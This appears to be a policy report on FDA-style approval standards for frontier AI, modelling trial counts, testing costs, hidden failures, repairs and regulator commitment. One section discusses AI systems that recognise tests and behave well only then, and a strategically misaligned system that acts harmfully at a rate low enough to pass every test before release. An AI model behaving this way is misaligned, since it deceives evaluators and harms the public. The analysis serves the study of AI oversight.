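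The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It also argues that large technology companies treat fines as an ordinary expense but must comply when they otherwise cannot sell a product. The Illinois fines are small enough to be treated this way. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for civil penalties tied to global revenue and legal authority to block or deter deployment.

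Opponents object to the delay an approval standard would cause. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medicine, because the model could speed up work across the whole economy. It adds that big companies can afford lawyers and late releases, while start-ups and universities cannot. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think approval regulation could survive a free-speech challenge. But Congress would have to pass a new law, and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for the pace of AI.

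The amount of delay and evidence an approval standard would produce depends on the kind of failure the regulator wants to rule out.

### How many clean trials does a rare failure take?

In the basic model, good and bad news about a product both arrive continually. A dangerous failure of an AI system may instead be rare and unmistakable. Suppose a good system never fails and a bad one fails once in 1,000 trials. A trial could be one attempt to make the system help with an attack, or one long unsupervised task. The belief that the system is good starts at 0.40, as in the running example. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

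One failure proves that the system is bad. A clean trial is certain with a good system and has a probability of 0.999 with a bad one, so it raises the odds very slightly. After n clean trials,

odds = starting odds/0.999ⁿ

Raising a belief from 0.40 to 0.95 means multiplying the odds by 28.5, which takes about 3,350 clean trials. Reaching 0.99 takes about 5,000 in total.

The developer's decisions differ from a drug company's. Each clean trial raises the belief that the system is safe and leaves fewer trials to go, so continuing looks better after each one, and a developer that starts never quits before a failure. A stricter standard therefore affects only whether the developer starts, whereas in the earlier examples it made the applicant give up sooner after bad results.

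With a standard of 0.95, the chance of approval is 0.40/0.95, or 42 percent. A good system goes through all 3,350 trials and a bad one through about 965 on average, for an overall average of 1,920. The developer can therefore expect to profit from testing if approval is worth more than 1,920/0.42, or about 4,600 times the cost of a trial.

| Approval standard | Clean trials needed | Bad systems approved | Average trials run | Value of approval at which testing starts, in trials |
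|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 810 | 44% | 660 | 990 |
| 0.84 | 2,060 | 13% | 1,350 | 2,800 |
| 0.95 | 3,350 | 3.5% | 1,920 | 4,600 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 0.7% | 2,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.999 | 7,300 | 0.07% | 3,500 | 8,800 |

In this example, raising the standard from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts false approvals about fiftyfold and only doubles the number of clean trials. Rarer failures take many more trials to rule out. If a bad system fails once in a million trials, every number of trials in the table is a thousand times larger, so a standard of 0.95 requires 3.35 million clean trials and approval has to be worth 4.6 million.

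If waiting costs the regulator nothing, its best standard is the highest one at which the developer will still start testing. If approval is worth the cost of 5,000 trials to the developer, that standard is about 0.965. With the usual payoffs of 1 and −1.5, the regulator then gets 0.38 out of a possible 0.40. A standard of 0.90 would reduce this by 12 percent, but a standard of 0.97 would reduce it to zero, because the developer would not test. A regulator that is unsure what approval is worth to the developer should therefore set its standard somewhat below its best guess of the highest one the developer would accept.

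These counts assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Five thousand versions of the same request would provide much less evidence.

### What does testing cost, and who pays?

A trial can be an automated prompt that costs a few cents or several days of an expert's time, so there is no standard price. With illustrative prices of $1 and $1,000 per trial and a standard of 0.95, testing starts at the following values of approval.

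| How often a bad system fails | Trial costs $1 | Trial costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 trials | $4,600 | $4.6 million |
| Once in a million | $4.6 million | $4.6 billion |
| Once in a billion | $4.6 billion | $4.6 trillion |

In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million, and a developer probably wouldn't spend that much on a model worth less. So at $1 a trial, testing costs would not stop a frontier developer from ruling out failures that occur once in a million uses. The same costs could stop a small company whose model was worth $3 million, which supports the claim that approval favours large incumbents. If each trial cost $1,000, testing costs could stop almost any developer.

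Developers would not necessarily pay for all the testing. In May, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced testing agreements with developers, who often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres assess models, because they do not depend on developers' money. Publicly funded testing would make developers more willing to seek approval. But in McClellan's model, applicants' own testing costs help deter those who know their product is bad, and publicly funded testing would remove this deterrent.

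### Hidden failures and repaired systems

Hidden results are a bigger problem in AI than in medicine because AI trials are cheap. Suppose a developer knows that its system fails on average once in 1,000 trials, and the regulator requires 3,350 trials in a row without a failure. Each attempt has a 3.5 percent chance of success. If the developer can hide each failure and start again, it needs about 27,500 trials on average to succeed. At $1 a trial, it would spend about $27,500 on an approval that may be worth billions.

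The regulator could ask for a longer clean run. If approval is worth a billion trials, a run of about 13,800 trials is enough to make this bluff unprofitable. But this works only if a clean run is hard to produce by other means, such as changing the system, which a developer can usually do.

The model of drug approval assumes that the product stays the same throughout testing. AI departs from this model most in that developers can repair a system that tests poorly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a release gate at which the regulator could respond to poor results by requiring more tests, more safeguards or more training. Adding safeguards or training would change the product that the tests are supposed to evaluate.

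Suppose each repaired version has an independent 0.40 chance of being good and goes through new trials. Under a standard of 0.95, the developer needs 4,600 trials on average for each approval, counting those of failed versions. That is the same threshold as before, so a developer willing to start testing is also willing to repair and try again. It repairs about 1.4 versions for each approval, compared with 0.5 under a standard of 0.60. The higher standard therefore leads to safer systems as well as more evidence about them.

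This depends on the new trials being different from the old ones. A developer that trains its system to pass the trial it failed learns nothing from passing it. Dave and colleagues studied a related problem in a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Developers invested partly in whatever raised their scores, and the published score was always the best one so far. Moving from public to private test questions narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Developers could still use their scores to infer part of what a private benchmark rewarded. Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test, not forecasts.

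The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's proposed framework would require testing by an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### A checklist that developers can get around

A regulator would probably want a system to meet several requirements, such as refusing to help with biological weapons and refusing to help with cyberattacks. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that incentives may not be able to enforce such a checklist perfectly.

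In their model, a developer knows whether its system complies. It pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence like the profit licence of Bates and colleagues, which caps what the developer can charge based on its test results. The regulator wants every non-compliant developer to expect a loss and every compliant one to expect a profit.

Suppose a system must refuse at least 75 percent of dangerous requests in both biology and cyber. System A refuses 100 percent in biology and 60 percent in cyber, and System B does the reverse, so both fail. But a service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 80 percent in both areas and complies. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what A and B would earn. If the licence terms leave both A and B with no expected profit, the service has none either, so the regulator must either keep out a compliant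 service or let in a non-compliant system.

Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect outcome is possible only if the set of non-compliant systems includes its boundary and every random mixture of its members. A single limit on the failure rate meets this condition, because a mixture of two systems that fail too often also fails too often, but a list of separate limits usually doesn't. A regulator can restore the condition by treating every such mixture as non-compliant, but then some compliant developers stay away. The result concerns only whether developers expect a profit, so it does not limit a regulator that can forbid release.

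### Systems that behave differently when tested

Unlike a drug, an AI system may recognise when it is being tested. If a bad system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its failures appear a tenth as often, and meeting an approval standard of 0.95 takes 33,500 clean trials instead of 3,350.

The problem is worse if some bad systems can recognise every test. Suppose the regulator thinks one bad system in ten can do this. No number of clean trials can then raise its belief that a system is safe above 0.87. A standard of 0.95 is reachable only if the regulator thinks that fewer than 3.5 percent of bad systems can recognise every test. If the regulator's estimate is higher, the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as an examination of what happens inside the model.

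*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a system that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the evaluator does not deploy the system, neither side gains anything. If the system is deployed and takes its preferred action, it scores 1, and the evaluator scores 1 or −1 depending on the action. In a well-designed evaluation, the system cannot tell testing from deployment, so it must follow the same policy in both.

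Even then, tests give little protection if real uses greatly outnumber them. A calculation for this report extends the game to 5,000 tests followed by a million uses. The system scores 1 if it causes harm at least once in use, and the evaluator rejects it if it causes harm in a test. Since the system cannot tell tests from real uses, it can only choose how often to act harmfully. It scores best by doing so about once in 190,000 occasions. It then has a 97 percent chance of passing every test, and after release it almost certainly causes harm at least once. The clean record raises the regulator's belief that the system is safe only from 0.40 to 0.41.

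This is a pessimistic case, since few systems may calculate so precisely. An evaluator can also focus on the situations where a harmful action would achieve the most. These come up less often in real use, so the number of tests can be large compared with the number of real occurrences.

### Rivals, customers and outsiders

The applicant in Henry and Ottaviani's model has no competitors, but AI developers race to release. If approval loses 1 percent of its value for every 100 trials because rivals are catching up, its initial value must be about 6,400 times the cost of a trial for a developer to gain from testing to a standard of 0.95. Without rivals, the same initial value would be enough for a standard of 0.99.

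The race between developers could matter less for two reasons. Many copies of a system can take tests at the same time, so the delay may come mostly from people checking results and repairing faults. A standard that applies to all developers would also make rivals wait, although a state or national standard cannot make foreign competitors wait.

Customers may pay for some safety without any regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the price of access, and the businesses may add safety training of their own. Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.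 The supplier may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what the extra safety is worth to others.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment, whether it applies to the supplier or to the businesses, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. He cites a related model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak regulation can reduce safety. In these models, spending makes the product safer instead of revealing whether it is safe. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, the main risks an approval standard would address.

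Those risks fall partly on people who never use the system. If a bad release harms society a thousand times as much as a good one benefits it, the break-even belief is 0.999. Reaching that belief takes 7,300 clean trials in the example, nine times as many as reaching a break-even belief of 0.60. A regulator can therefore still set an approval standard when harms to outsiders are large, if it can estimate them. Carpenter and Ezell object that the regulator may be unable to estimate these harms, in which case it cannot calculate a break-even belief.

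### Low, high and unreachable standards

The table applies the example to a developer for whom approval is worth as much as 5,000 trials cost. It also considers a sharper test, in which a bad system fails once in 100 trials instead of once in 1,000, at the same cost per trial. Skilled testers who try to provoke failures could have this effect.

| Standard | Average trials run | Bad systems approved | What a sharper test is worth to the developer, in trials |
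|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.60) | 660 | 44% | 590 |
| High but reachable (0.95) | 1,920 | 3.5% | 1,730 |
| Unreachable with present tests (0.99) | 0 | 0% | 1,760 |
| Unreachable with any test | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A low standard produces a lot of shallow testing. The developer would test any system for which the starting belief was above 0.13, compared with 0.36 under the high standard, and would stop as soon as the evidence met the standard. It would have little reason to look for better tests. If the developer already tests more than the low standard requires to satisfy its customers, the standard has no effect.

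Under a high but reachable standard, the developer tests fewer systems, because weak ones drop out, and tests each one more thoroughly, so its total testing costs could rise or fall. A better test saves it almost three times as much as under the low standard, so it should spend more on research into testing. This prediction holds only if the regulator understands the new test well enough to accept fewer trials. Even then, a developer that suspects its system is bad would prefer the less precise test.

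If a standard is unreachable, developers stop testing for approval, but the effect on their research into new tests depends on why it is unreachable. If current tests are too slow or too expensive, a developer still has a strong reason to invent a more informative one, because that would let it enter the market. If no test could satisfy the regulator, the developer has no such reason, and it might sell the model abroad or keep it for its own use. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges to approval regulation. The Illinois law at least requires large developers' frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

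Developers probably invest less in improving tests than these figures suggest, because rivals can copy a published method. They may also shift money from risks the standard leaves out to those it covers.

All of these predictions are untested on AI, since nobody has yet observed how developers respond to an approval standard. The drug evidence on whether lighter requirements lead to more trials is inconclusive. To test the predictions, researchers would need to know how many evaluations developers run on each model, what those evaluations cost, and how many models developers abandon or repair after a failure. The Illinois audits may produce some of this information from 2028, but it will reflect how developers respond to audits, not to an approval standard.

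### Commitment, refunds, staged release and registers

In the example, whether the developer starts testing depends on whether the regulator commits to a standard. If the regulator promises a standard of 0.95, a developer that values approval at 5,000 trials expects a net gain worth about 190 trials and starts testing. After 3,350 clean trials, the regulator would like to raise the standard to 0.99. The developer would agree to run the extra 1,650 trials, since it has already run the earlier ones. But if it had foreseen the change, it would have expected a net loss worth about 575 trials and would not have started. It would also not start if the standard were secret and it thought 0.95 and 0.99 were equally likely.

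The federal scheme has been unpredictable. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable after Anthropic had tested the model with officials and, by its own account, received assurances that it was safe. Anthropic shut the model down for weeks and released it again with new safeguards. Cato argues that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous or what would have made it safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval but considers this arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has an established process. The government finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished.

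A regulator can commit to an amount of evidence without publishing the test questions. It could announce, for example, that a system must pass 5,000 trials from a private set without a failure, and that each repaired version must be tested on new ones. Developers would know the standard but could not train their systems on the answers. The rule would have to let the regulator adopt better tests, because formal rules change slowly.

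Refunds can make a developer willing to test to a strict standard. In the example, the developer would test to a standard of 0.99 if the regulator refunded about 29 percent of the cost of an approved system's trials. Even with the refund, a developer that knew its system was bad would start testing only if approval was worth at least the cost of about 146,000 trials.

Staged release can supply evidence about failures too rare to find in advance. If 10,000 people each use a system 335 times without a failure, that amounts to 3.35 million clean trials, enough to raise the belief that the system is good from 0.40 to 0.95 when bad systems fail once in a million uses. Early access for trusted partners under the federal scheme could provide such evidence, although its stated aim is to improve cybersecurity. The method works only if people notice and report failures and if the first failure is not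 a catastrophe, as the models of withdrawal also require.

A register of tests would stop developers from hiding failed runs if it recorded the version of the system, the planned number of trials and the result. Developers could still try the tests informally on an unregistered version. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who might notice these informal tests, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

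Registration could also discourage repairs, because a regulator that sees earlier versions failed may doubt that the next one is fixed. If the regulator initially gives a repaired version a 0.20 probability of being safe, instead of 0.40, testing to a standard of 0.95 is worthwhile only when approval is worth at least about 7,900 trials. The developer in the example would then abandon the system after its first failure, even if more repairs would have made it safe.
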